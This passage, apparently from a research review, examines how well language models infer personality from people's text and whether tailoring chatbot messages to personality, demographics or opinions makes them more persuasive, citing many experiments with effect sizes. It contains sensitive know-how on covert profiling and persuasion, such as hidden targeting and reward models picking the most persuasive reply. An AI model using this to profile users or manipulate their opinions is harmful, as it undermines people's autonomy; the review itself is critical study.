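where r is the correlation between single years. Two years give 0.61 for conscientiousness and 0.75 for openness. A common rule of thumb asks for about 0.7 in research and 0.9 for decisions about individuals. Reaching 0.9 would take six years of posts for openness and more than eleven for conscientiousness. These people posted only about 35 to 59 times a year, so a heavy chatbot user might supply enough text much sooner. Some of them also presumably changed between the two years, which would make the scores look less reliable than they were. On the other hand, someone who posts about the same football club for two years will get stable scores whether or not football has anything to do with their personality.

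Other studies report similar or somewhat better consistency over shorter periods. Fan and colleagues found acceptable reliability overall, including in 61 people they tested twice. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald and colleagues compared scores from two halves of the data and found an average reliability of 0.70.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between the two kinds of reliability most clearly. It proposes five checks for any psychological score that a language model produces: whether the score repeats on the same text, agrees with an older text-analysis tool, follows what people report at the time, adds to existing measures and satisfies experts who don't know which method produced it. The researchers tried the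 checks on daily stress, using voice diaries from 279 Korean call-centre workers. GPT-5.2's scores for features such as negative emotion had an average single-run reliability of 0.94, but the day-to-day stability of negative emotion was only 0.34. A good measure of stress should vary like this because stress comes and goes, but a measure of personality should be more stable.

### Factor structure

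In a sound Big Five questionnaire, the answers form five clusters. For example, people who report more anxiety also tend to report more low mood, and people who report being more sociable tend to report more energy. Fan and colleagues found a similar structure in their inferred scores.

*Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring* (Dukanovic and Krpan, 2025) found roughly the same among 159 people in Serbia and Montenegro, 45 of whom were candidates for jobs at a bank. Its GPT-4 chatbot asked one open question about each of 15 narrower traits, three within each of the Big Five, and scored the answers. The five-factor model fitted these scores acceptably, with a comparative fit index of 0.905, just above the conventional minimum of 0.90.

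Internal consistency is a weaker test for a language model than for a questionnaire. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text about the Big Five, so it may give matching scores for anxiety and low mood because that text links them, even when a candidate's answers don't. The neuroticism scores seem to show this problem. Their internal consistency was 0.85, the highest of the five traits, but their correlation with the questionnaire's neuroticism scores was only 0.09.

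### Discriminant validity

A score for agreeableness should measure agreeableness and little else. In Fan's study, the inferred scores for different traits correlated with one another at 0.35 on average, not far below their 0.48 correlation with the matching questionnaire scores. Questionnaire scores for different traits also correlate somewhat, but Fan and colleagues judged the discriminant validity of the inferred scores relatively poor.

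The hiring study shows the problem trait by trait. Good scores would have high numbers on the diagonal (in bold) and numbers near zero elsewhere.

| Chatbot's score | Openness (questionnaire) | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | **0.36** | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | **0.45** | 0.30 | 0.09 | −0.22 |
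| Extraversion | 0.24 | 0.22 | **0.44** | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.34 | **0.26** | −0.27 |
| Neuroticism | 0.06 | −0.13 | −0.10 | 0.07 | **0.09** |

The chatbot's scores measure conscientiousness and extraversion reasonably well. Its agreeableness score correlates more strongly with extraversion than with agreeableness. Each of the other four scores, when reversed, predicts a candidate's neuroticism better than the neuroticism score does.

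One likely reason the scores don't separate traits well is that all five often come from the same text, so a cheerful, articulate person scores well on every trait. Liu (2023), in *Assessing Personality through a Chatbot-based Structured Interview*, tested a remedy on interviews with 1,043 employees. Models trained on all of a person's answers together had good reliability and convergent validity but poor discriminant validity. When Liu trained each model only on answers to questions about its own trait, discriminant validity improved substantially, but the evidence for reliability and convergent validity became mixed. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues, in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, also had trouble separating traits and concluded that the method of measurement influenced the scores more than the individual traits did.

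Ordinary chatbot users don't answer questions about each trait, so it matters whether other text can yield valid personality scores. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, scored 133 people's personalities from a chat about their vocational interests. The scores had convergent and discriminant validity comparable to that of scores from questions meant to reveal personality, and language models distinguished between traits better overall than purpose-trained models did. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota and colleagues also found evidence of discriminant validity, but questions about specific traits worked better than generic ones because people gave more relevant information. Both results could be right, because people describe themselves when they explain what work they enjoy.

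Ringwald and colleagues had better results with psychological problems such as negative affectivity (frequent distress) and disinhibition (poor impulse control). They averaged the scores that six models, including GPT-5, gave to 108 people's diaries. The averaged scores correlated with people's own daily ratings at 0.42 on average, and each score correlated most strongly with the rating for the same domain. With a separate questionnaire from the start of the study, the average correlation was only 0.28, and several scores correlated most strongly with the wrong domain. But people's own daily ratings didn't clearly separate the questionnaire's domains either, so the language models don't fully explain the mismatches.

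### Self-report as the standard of comparison

Most of these comparisons treat the questionnaire as correct, but people can misjudge themselves. *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* points out that self-reports are also open to several kinds of response bias. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* calls validation against self-reports "inherently circular" because nobody can observe a person's true personality directly.

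Fan's models learned to reproduce students' self-reports, which makes validating them against self-reports even more circular. If lazy students described themselves as hard-working, a perfect model would score them as hard-working too, and its correlation with the questionnaire would be 1.

Models can also be trained on other people's ratings instead of self-reports. Liu tried both, and the models trained on interviewers' ratings produced better scores overall. Other people's ratings don't agree closely with self-reports either. For psychological problems, Ringwald and colleagues cite typical correlations of 0.43 to 0.45 between self-ratings and ratings by others, about the same as their language models achieved. A correlation of 0.42 with self-reports may therefore be near the maximum for any outside rater.

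Researchers can also use the fallibility of questionnaires to excuse a model's errors. Jeong and colleagues had three experts review 42 cases in which a statistical model using GPT-5.2's scores had wrongly predicted whether a stress questionnaire would put someone above a cut-off. When the model had predicted high stress and the questionnaire showed low stress, 53% of the causes the experts selected concerned the questionnaire. In the opposite cases, half concerned the model. The exercise is useful, but the experts could see the model's predictions, and their initials match those of three of the paper's authors. Independent experts might have attributed more of the errors to the model.

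Researchers can correct a correlation for random error in the questionnaire, though not for bias. The formula divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities multiplied together:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of profile × reliability of questionnaire)

To correct for the questionnaire alone, set the profile's reliability to 1. Marengo and colleagues used a ten-item questionnaire with only two items per trait, and the internal consistency of its agreeableness scale was just 0.32. The models' combined agreeableness score correlated with it at 0.14, so

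corrected r = 0.14 / √0.32 ≈ 0.14 / 0.57 ≈ 0.25

They report 0.24, and rounding probably explains the difference. The corrected figure estimates how well the profile would agree with a questionnaire that had no random error.

One problem with this correction is that it raises correlations most when the questionnaire is least reliable. Agreeableness's reliability of 0.32 raises its correlation by 77%, while extraversion's 0.70 raises its correlation by only 20%. Internal consistency also tends to understate the reliability of very short scales, because their few items deliberately cover different sides of a trait. If the true reliability of the agreeableness scale were 0.60, the corrected correlation would be 0.18. The correction also widens the margin of error for agreeableness, from roughly 0.08–0.19 to 0.15–0.34, without counting any uncertainty about the reliability itself. The paper's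 abstract gives only the corrected correlations, 0.18 to 0.31, without labeling them as corrected. The raw correlations were 0.13 to 0.23.

Correcting a correlation for the questionnaire's unreliability is fair when estimating how well a profile matches the person's real trait, but correcting for the profile's own unreliability makes much less sense when a chatbot will use that profile. Suppose a profile with a reliability of 0.30 correlates at 0.25 with a questionnaire whose reliability is 0.70. Correcting for both gives 0.55, but that is the estimated correlation for a profile without measurement error, which the chatbot doesn't have.

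### Predicting behaviour and other outcomes

Testing criterion validity partly avoids the reliance on self-report, because grades and supervisors' ratings don't come from the questionnaire. The correlations will probably be modest, though. Dukanovic and Krpan cite an analysis of many studies in which questionnaire scores for conscientiousness and extraversion correlated with sales performance at only 0.31 and 0.22, even after correction.

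Fan and colleagues obtained 407 students' grades and peer ratings of how well they had adjusted to college. The inferred scores had low criterion validity against these measures. In the hiring study, none of the chatbot's scores predicted education or job level, while the questionnaire's conscientiousness score predicted education. However, the questionnaire didn't predict job level either, and only 38 of the 159 people held management or executive jobs. Education and job level also reflect what people had already achieved, and may be poor guides to how well they would do the job.

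Liu applied the trained models to 74 managers and compared the scores with ratings from the managers' supervisors. Models trained on pooled answers had virtually no criterion validity, and those trained on trait-specific answers had low validity. A study of 74 people would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about 60% of the time, so Liu's result rules out strong prediction but not the modest prediction that questionnaires achieve.

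Chawota and colleagues report evidence of criterion validity, and Wright and colleagues' scores predicted daily behaviour. In the diary study, the language models' scores for negative affectivity correlated at 0.54 with ratings from clinical interviews, and those for detachment and disinhibition at 0.28 and 0.32. The scores for antagonism and anankastia (rigid perfectionism and self-control) didn't correlate significantly with the interview ratings, but people's own daily ratings didn't either.

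### What a questionnaire might miss

An inferred score could be useful even if it predicts less well than a questionnaire, provided it adds new information. In some analyses, adding Fan's inferred scores to the questionnaire scores improved predictions. K-State (2023) gives the example of extraversion predicting grades and college adjustment.

This is compatible with low criterion validity. With two predictors, the share of variation in an outcome that they explain together is

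R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2 r₁ r₂ r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are their correlations with the outcome and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the questionnaire correlates with grades at 0.20, the inferred score at 0.15, and the two with each other at 0.48. The questionnaire alone explains 4.0% of the variation and both together explain 4.4%. The inferred score contributes something, but not much. Five traits and two outcomes also gave Fan and colleagues at least ten chances to find an improvement, so finding it in some analyses is only moderate evidence.

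Sylvara and colleagues found that adding inferred scores to questionnaire scores improved the prediction of helpful behaviour at work. Participants reported this behaviour themselves, which should have favoured the questionnaire, so the result is somewhat more impressive than it first looks. In the hiring study, adding inferred scores did not improve the prediction of education or job level.

Jeong and colleagues found by far the largest gain. Adding GPT-5.2's scores to demographic facts, a depression questionnaire and Big Five scores raised the explained variation in daily stress from 13.2% to 30.4%, while adding scores from an older word-counting program raised it to only 16.9%. But the workers rated their stress just after describing it aloud, so the model was scoring something close to the rating itself. A personality score inferred from old chats would not have that advantage.

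Inferred scores may also be harder to fake. Fan argues that job applicants can easily see which questionnaire answers look good, but don't know which features of their language matter. To test this, Dukanovic and Krpan matched 33 job candidates with 33 similar people who weren't applying for anything. On a five-point scale, the candidates rated their own conscientiousness about half a point higher than the comparison group did, while none of the chatbot's scores differed significantly between the groups. This could mean that the chatbot's scores are unaffected by boasting, or that they are mostly noise. With 33 people per group, the comparison had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

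The diaries give a more specific reason to think that text and questionnaires capture different things. The language models' anankastia scores correlated with symptoms of anxiety and depression in the clinical interviews, while people's own ratings of anankastia did not correlate with anything the interviews measured. Questionnaires picked up more antagonism, in that people admitted to more callous and impulsive behaviour when asked directly than they volunteered in a diary. An inferred profile could therefore be a useful supplement to a questionnaire, even if it is not good enough to replace one.

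### Different groups and languages

A fair measure should be equally accurate for everyone it scores. Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predicted several traits from Facebook posts more accurately for women and younger people. Fan and colleagues found strong evidence that their results held across samples, but this doesn't settle whether the scores are fair to minority groups, a question Medical Xpress (2023) lists as still open. Ringwald and colleagues could not test for demographic bias in their sample of English-speaking adults.

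The studies in Italy, Serbia and Montenegro show that models can extract some information about personality from languages other than English. But the studies used different models, texts and questionnaires, so comparing their correlations with American ones can't isolate the effect of language. The Korean study shows how a particular language can make text harder to score consistently. Korean speakers often leave out the word "I", and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed less about how much people focused on themselves than about any other feature.

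### Good enough for groups, not for individuals

| Standard | Comparing large groups | Judging one person |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability on the same text | Met | Met, especially with averaged runs |
| Reliability across texts and time | Adequate with plenty of text | Usually too low |
| Factor structure | Mostly met | Little bearing on one person's score |
| Discriminant validity | Weak, but better with questions about each trait | Not met |
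| Criterion validity | Low to moderate | Not met |
| Added value over questionnaires | Some, in some analyses | Unproven |
| Equal accuracy across groups and languages | Largely untested | Largely untested |

Inferred scores are more accurate for group averages than for individuals because random errors cancel out. With Fan's correlation of 0.48, if a person's inferred extraversion is one standard deviation above average, the best estimate of their questionnaire score is 0.48 standard deviations above average, but the 95% range runs from about the 11th percentile to the 99th. For the average of 1,000 such people, the margin is about 0.05 standard deviations either way.

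Systematic errors don't cancel out. The models that scored the Italian Facebook posts rated users lower on agreeableness and conscientiousness than the users rated themselves. A comparison between two groups would still be fair if the models underrated both equally, but not if they underrated older people more than younger people, for example.

A chatbot that adapts to its user has to judge one person at a time. With a correlation of 0.48, a chatbot that divided people into a more extraverted half and a less extraverted half would put about a third of them in the wrong half. Short chats with a plain assistant gave a much lower correlation.

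## Does matching a message to someone's personality make it more persuasive?

A chatbot that misjudges its user's personality will tailor its message to traits the user doesn't have. To test whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive when the profile is right, researchers measure personality with a questionnaire instead of guessing. If tailoring adds little even then, a chatbot that has to infer the same traits from chat messages is unlikely to gain much from tailoring.

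Psychologists were testing this idea long before language models existed. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites a review of 702 experimental tests in which matching a message to its audience had an average effect of r = 0.17. That is equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between two groups of equal size. Results from experiments with AI range from clear benefits to a loss of persuasiveness, partly because the experiments tested different things.

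### Four meanings of personalisation

Someone selling a phone to an extravert could praise its usefulness at parties or just be chatty. Researchers use the word "personalisation" for both, and also for mentioning a customer's job or answering a customer's objection.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) borrows a classification from Hawkins and colleagues that separates content matching from contextualisation. Content matching addresses whatever determines whether a person will act, while contextualisation puts the message in a familiar setting, such as the person's work or hobbies. For example, a bank clerk contextualises by explaining a loan to a football fan through football analogies, and matches content by showing a customer who fears hidden fees that there are none.

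The AI experiments fall roughly into four kinds:

| What the researchers adapt | What they adapt it to | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The selling points | A personality trait | A phone advertisement about parties for extraverts |
| The chatbot's manner | A personality trait | Exclamation marks and emojis for extraverts |
| The framing of the arguments | Age, job, politics or values | Hospital analogies for a nurse |
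| The choice of arguments | The person's opinion and reasons for it | Figures on low earners for someone who thinks a sugar tax hurts the poor |

Only experiments that adapt something to a trait test the worry about personality directly. The largest ones used demographics or opinions instead.

### Advertisements written for a trait

The best-known evidence for personality matching comes from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, the researchers had GPT-3 write iPhone advertisements for people high or low in each of four Big Five traits. Each prompt was a single sentence, such as a request for an ad for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". The researchers left out the fifth trait, neuroticism, because they expected a message written for emotionally stable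 people to appeal to everyone.

The 120 participants saw the two advertisements for each trait side by side, marked on an 11-point scale which they found more effective, and then filled in a personality questionnaire. Each additional standard deviation of extraversion was associated with a shift of 0.40 standard deviations towards the advertisement written for extraverts. The figures for openness and conscientiousness were 0.36 and 0.29, and agreeableness had no significant effect. When 471 new participants rated the same advertisements, the effects for extraversion, openness and conscientiousness were smaller, at 0.29, 0.16 and 0.20. Telling some of them that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities made no detectable difference.

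Matz and colleagues found something similar for moral values. Participants divided 100 points among five speeches in favour of climate action, each appealing to a different value. People who cared more about fairness, authority or loyalty gave more points to the matching speech (effects of 0.25, 0.22 and 0.17), but the effects for care and purity were not significant.

These results show that people's taste in messages varies with their personality and values. Because the participants were choosing between messages for different kinds of people, the results don't show that a matched message changes anyone's mind, or even that people prefer it to one that isn't tailored to a personality or set of values. An introvert may prefer the introvert's advertisement only because the other one is full of parties.

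Two of the later studies are stricter tests. In one, 320 people each saw a single iPhone advertisement. They rated it as more effective when it matched their extraversion, but matching had almost no effect on how much they said they would pay for the phone.

The last study compared tailored advertisements with generic ones. Matz and colleagues invited back people who had taken the personality questionnaire six to nine months earlier, and 297 took part. For each person, ChatGPT wrote one advertisement for a weekend in Rome and one for Nike sneakers, based on whichever of three traits was furthest from average. For example, someone low in conscientiousness read that there was no need for schedules or plans in Rome.

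Among people seeing their first Rome advertisement, those who got a tailored one rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale and offered $117 more for the trip. The $117 figure is very uncertain, since the published interval for the standardised effect, 0.01 to 0.47, converts to roughly $5 to $228. Comparing the same people's responses to both advertisements gave differences of 0.24 points and $58. For the sneakers, every difference was in the expected direction but none was significant.

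This is the most direct evidence that matching a personality trait can make a message more persuasive than a neutral one, though it comes from only one of the two products. Another possible explanation is that a prompt describing a particular reader leads ChatGPT to write livelier copy that everybody prefers. To rule this out, the experimenters would have needed to show some people advertisements written for somebody else.

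Across all seven studies, 30 of 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were significant. That is far more than chance would produce, but many of the effects came from the same people or messages, so they are not all independent.

Simchon and colleagues tested political advertisements and a single trait, openness. British participants rated how persuasive ten advertisements were on a scale from 1 to 5, and then answered 12 questions about their openness. A language model had already scored each advertisement for its appeal to open people. The mismatch between a person and an advertisement was

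mismatch = |z(person's openness) − z(advertisement's openness)|

where z converts each score to standard deviations from the average.

Ratings of real Facebook advertisements fell by 0.07 per unit of mismatch with the person's personality in a study of 440 people, and by 0.08 in a repeat with about 800. The researchers then had AI models rewrite advertisements for people high or low in openness. Ratings fell by 0.01 per unit of mismatch for GPT-3's versions, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and by 0.03 for those from the newer ChatGPT.

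Simchon and colleagues call these effects small but argue that they add up in a large electorate. They estimate that removing a typical mismatch would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They count people as persuaded if their rating of the advertisement passes the midpoint of the scale, which does not necessarily mean that they changed their opinion or vote. In three later studies, an overlapping team found that warnings did not remove the advantage of personality-tailored political advertisements (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

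### Chatbots that imitate the user's personality

People tend to like others who resemble them, so a chatbot might become more persuasive by behaving like its user. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 1,000 British adults. They measured each person's extraversion and opinion on a topic, such as space exploration or higher taxes for the rich. Participants then talked for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 told to be extraverted or introverted and to argue for or against the topic.

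The extraverted and introverted versions of the chatbot changed opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 and 0.200 points, and matching the chatbot's personality to the participant's made no significant difference. Introverts trusted the introverted version less than extraverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that two reserved partners may struggle to keep a conversation going.

In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) varied a chatbot's manner and its arguments separately in the same experiment. They asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers used data from real companies but hid the names, and chose companies that an investor could sensibly rank in any order. Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance. After the discussion, participants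 ranked the companies again.

For half the participants, the chatbot adapted its style to their Big Five scores by changing its tone, punctuation, hedging and reply length. A highly extraverted person got exclamation marks and emojis. Independently of this, half got arguments tied to their circumstances and values, including their job, age and income. Every version used the same evidence about the companies and went through the same six stages of argument.

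Tying the arguments to people's lives raised the share who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of a larger move towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the style to their personality did not bring them any closer to the chatbot's ranking. The average move was 1.22 with matching and 1.25 without, out of a possible 4. More people changed their ranking at all when the style matched (53.3% against 40.8%), but this difference was not significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

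The style treatment was much weaker than the personal arguments, so the results don't show that content matters and style doesn't. Participants who got the matched style rated the chatbot's adaptation to them at 5.23 out of 7, against 4.72 for those who didn't. For the personal arguments, the ratings were 5.57 and 3.39. An effect also had to be at least 0.37 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so a small benefit of matching someone's personality could easily have been missed.

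The effect of the personal arguments is puzzling too. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. These ratings shifted towards the chatbot's favourite, relative to the company it ranked last, by 27.6 points with personal arguments and 27.4 without. If the personal arguments were much more persuasive, one would expect them to produce a noticeably larger shift.

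### Arguments for a person's background

Personalized arguments did worse in an earlier and much larger experiment. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages and tested them on 8,587 Americans. Each message was about 200 words long and covered one of four issues. Some participants got a message written for their own demographic and political attributes, such as age, religion, occupation and party. Others got one based on false attributes or written without a profile, and a control group read nothing. The researchers told GPT-4 not to mention the attributes, so that the targeting would stay hidden.

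This table gives each kind of message's effect on support for the position, in percentage points relative to the control group:

| Issue | Correct profile | False profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| China sanctions | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| NATO support | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

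On average, correctly tailored messages did slightly worse than untailored ones, but not significantly so (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95% interval for the tailoring effect of about −3.6 to +0.8 points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small benefit, but its results are very hard to reconcile with a benefit of several points. Giving GPT-4 more attributes didn't clearly help either, as each additional attribute added 0.13 points on average (P = 0.20).

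For NATO, whether tailoring appeared to work depended on the comparison. Correctly tailored messages were 4.66 points more persuasive than falsely tailored ones, a highly significant difference, but 2.75 points less persuasive than untailored ones. An experimenter who had tested only the matched and mismatched messages would have reported that personalisation worked, even though a campaign would have persuaded more people by sending everyone the generic text.

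*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) seemed to find the opposite in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, and people often cite their experiment as proof that personal data makes AI more persuasive. They arranged 600 short online debates among 900 participants, who argued an assigned side of a question such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, but none received personality scores.

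When GPT-4 had these facts, debating it raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with debating a human who didn't have them (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the facts, the increase was 21.9%, which was not statistically significant. Testing whether the facts made the difference requires comparing GPT-4 with the facts to GPT-4 without them. The original paper gave a P value of 0.04 for this comparison and claimed a strong advantage for personalisation.

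That value came from a calculation error, and the correct value is 0.07, according to *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). The facts raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. If one person debates each version of GPT-4 and the results aren't tied, the version with the facts would come out ahead about 60% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 69%. The experiment was too small to show whether the facts helped. By the time the correction appeared in September 2026, other researchers, including Eder and colleagues, had repeated the original claim.

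Yazan and colleagues found that tailoring can backfire. They invented a city that was considering a flood barrier, so that none of their 407 British participants could already have an opinion about it. Participants read experts' advice to set aside money for the project's risks, decided whether to approve this budget, and then talked with a GPT-5.4 assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. In one version, the assistant said it would base its explanations on the person's background and used analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The researchers also varied the assistant's tone, which was either neutral or warm, with praise and emojis.

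When the assistant was neutral, tailoring the explanations lowered its effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. When it was warm, tailoring raised the effect by about 4 points, which only brought it back to about the level of the plain assistant. Neither warmth nor tailoring made a detectable difference to decisions. In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

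The analogies made answers about 21 words longer without adding anything about the flood barrier, so they may have diluted the arguments. Personal remarks may also have seemed odd from an otherwise cold assistant. But the evidence for harm is fairly weak. The effect of tailoring was smaller than the experiment could reliably detect, and significant effects found in such experiments tend to be overestimates. The effect also stopped being significant when Yazan and colleagues accounted for the length and readability of the answers, though the tailoring had itself changed both.

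### How tailoring compares with other ways to increase persuasion

The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues, are large enough to measure small differences. Models without personal information moved opinion by 8.5 points, and tailoring added an average of 0.43 points, or about 5%.

The researchers personalised the models in three ways. The simplest was to add a person's initial opinion, from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it to the model's prompt. The second was to fine-tune models on conversations that came with these opinions and explanations, plus nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and political party.

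The third method used a reward model, a second AI system that predicts how persuasive each possible reply will be. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the ordinary reward model on 56,283 conversations for which they knew how much people had changed their minds. The personalised version also used the person's opinions and demographic facts, both in training and when choosing replies. All three methods had similarly small effects.

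Other changes to the models often did much more:

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it (points) | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Reward model, open-source models | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Prompt to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computation in training | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |

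The reward model is a form of post-training, which is training done after a model has learned from its main body of text. It raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations did not significantly help the open-source models, and the reward model did little for commercial models, so post-training does not matter more than personalisation for every method and model. But commercial developers' own post-training can matter a great deal. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison.

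The figure for computation comes from a trend across all the models and involves some extrapolation. Among the commercial models alone, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable relation between size and persuasiveness, perhaps because each developer trains its models differently.

The results for different prompts may help explain why tailoring added so little. Telling models to provide facts and evidence worked best, while moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of a person's moral values, did significantly worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across prompts, each additional factual claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. If that relation is causal, all the personal information together added about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

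The tailoring effect may also be small because an untailored chatbot can still respond to what people write during the conversation. Someone who objects that a policy is too expensive will often say so in their first message, and the chatbot can then address the cost without a profile. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore measured the value of having personal information in addition to a conversation. The same information could be more useful in an advertisement or letter, where the reader can't reply, although Hackenburg and Margetts found no sign of this in the messages they tested.

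### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in what they adapted, what they used for comparison and what they measured:

| Experiment | Tailored to | Compared with | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, most studies | Traits or values | Messages for other kinds of people | Mostly ratings of messages | Mostly positive |
| Matz and colleagues, last study | One trait | Generic advertisements | Ratings and price offered | Positive for one of two products |
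| Simchon and colleagues | Openness | Less well-matched advertisements | Ratings of messages | Small but mostly positive |
| Eder and colleagues | Extraversion | Chatbot with the opposite manner | Opinion change | None detected |
| Rahman and colleagues, style | Big Five | Chatbot with a flat tone | Change in ranking | No movement towards the AI detected |
| Rahman and colleagues, arguments | Circumstances and values | Same chatbot without them | Change in ranking | Positive |
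| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics and politics | Generic messages | Support for a policy | None detected |
| Salvi and colleagues | Demographics | Same chatbot without them | Opinion change | Inconclusive |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions and demographics | Same models without them | Opinion change | 0.43 points |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | Same chatbot without them | Confidence in experts | Negative when neutral |

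Most of the evidence for personality matching comes from studies in which people rated advertisements, and the comparison was often an advertisement written for a different personality. Both choices favour matching, because people can like an advertisement without wanting the product any more than before, and an unremarkable message can look good compared with a mismatched one. Experiments that compared matched messages with untailored ones and measured changes in opinions or decisions have mostly found small or uncertain effects. The main exception is the arguments in the investment study.

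But most of these experiments didn't use personality. Only two matched a chatbot to people's traits and measured whether those people changed their minds, and both adapted only the chatbot's manner. None of the experiments in the table had a chatbot choose arguments to suit someone's personality and compared the resulting change in opinion with that from an untailored conversation. The closest evidence is on how much people would pay for a weekend in Rome, rather than on changes in opinion.

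Yazan and colleagues give an example of how a missing comparison can mislead. In three experiments on political persuasion by Lin and colleagues, the chatbot always personalised its answers, and personalisation came out as the most effective strategy in a later analysis. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in a fourth experiment, which included people who got no personalised answers.

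### Does tailoring add little, or have researchers done it badly?

The case that tailoring adds little starts from the fact that a single message already works on most people. Tailoring can help only to the extent that different messages work best on different people:

largest possible gain = average effect if everyone gets the message that works best on them − average effect of the best single message

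Suppose a factual message moves everyone by 10 points, while an appeal to loyalty moves half of people by 12 points and the other half by 4. The factual message is the best single message, because the loyalty appeal averages only 8. Perfect tailoring would give the loyalty appeal to the half who respond well to it and the factual message to everyone else, for an average of 11. A chatbot that knew everything relevant about each person would therefore gain just 1 point, even though people differ greatly in how they respond to the loyalty appeal.

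Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages tend to affect different groups in similar ways. Tailoring may make a message less persuasive if it replaces the strongest argument with a weaker one that suits the reader. That could be why the messages about China sanctions lost about 40% of their effect when GPT-4 tailored them.

The opposing view is that researchers have given the models poor information or poor instructions. Matz and colleagues used one-sentence prompts and one trait at a time. When they gave ChatGPT several traits at once, it wrote a separate sentence for each instead of combining them into a message for one person. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misunderstood what particular groups believe, or reduced them to off-putting stereotypes. Their participants hardly noticed the tailoring. Those who read a correctly tailored message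 were only about 4 percentage points more likely than those who read the generic one to think it would appeal most to someone somewhat similar to themselves.

Teeny and Matz made a related objection in a published letter. As Yazan and colleagues summarise it, tailoring to demographics shouldn't help if those demographics don't matter much to people, and personality or moral values would be a better basis. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their experiment didn't show that AI personalisation can't work. They had already described their result as more likely a lower bound than an upper bound.

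The evidence favours the view that tailoring a message to someone's demographics and existing opinions adds little. The personalised reward model was an especially strong attempt at tailoring because it learned from people's actual changes of opinion instead of a researcher's theory of what would appeal to them, but it still added less than a point. It had no personality scores to learn from, so its result can't show what an equally well-trained model could do with them.

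## How much does a more accurate profile add to influence?

If matching a message to someone's personality works at all, it should work better when the chatbot has the personality right. The size of the improvement matters because an operator can make profiles more accurate, for instance by instructing the chatbot to ask personal questions. No published experiment appears to have measured this by giving the same chatbot profiles of differing accuracy and comparing how far people changed their minds. Simple algebra gives a first estimate, and related experiments suggest where that estimate could be wrong.

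### A simple model

Suppose a chatbot can send one of two messages, one for extraverts (m = +1) and one for introverts (m = −1). T is a person's extraversion, in standard deviations from the average. Both messages are equally persuasive on average, but for any one person a message has an extra effect, in points, of

b × m × T

Someone one standard deviation above average in extraversion moves b points more than the average person after the message written for extraverts, and b points less after the one written for introverts.

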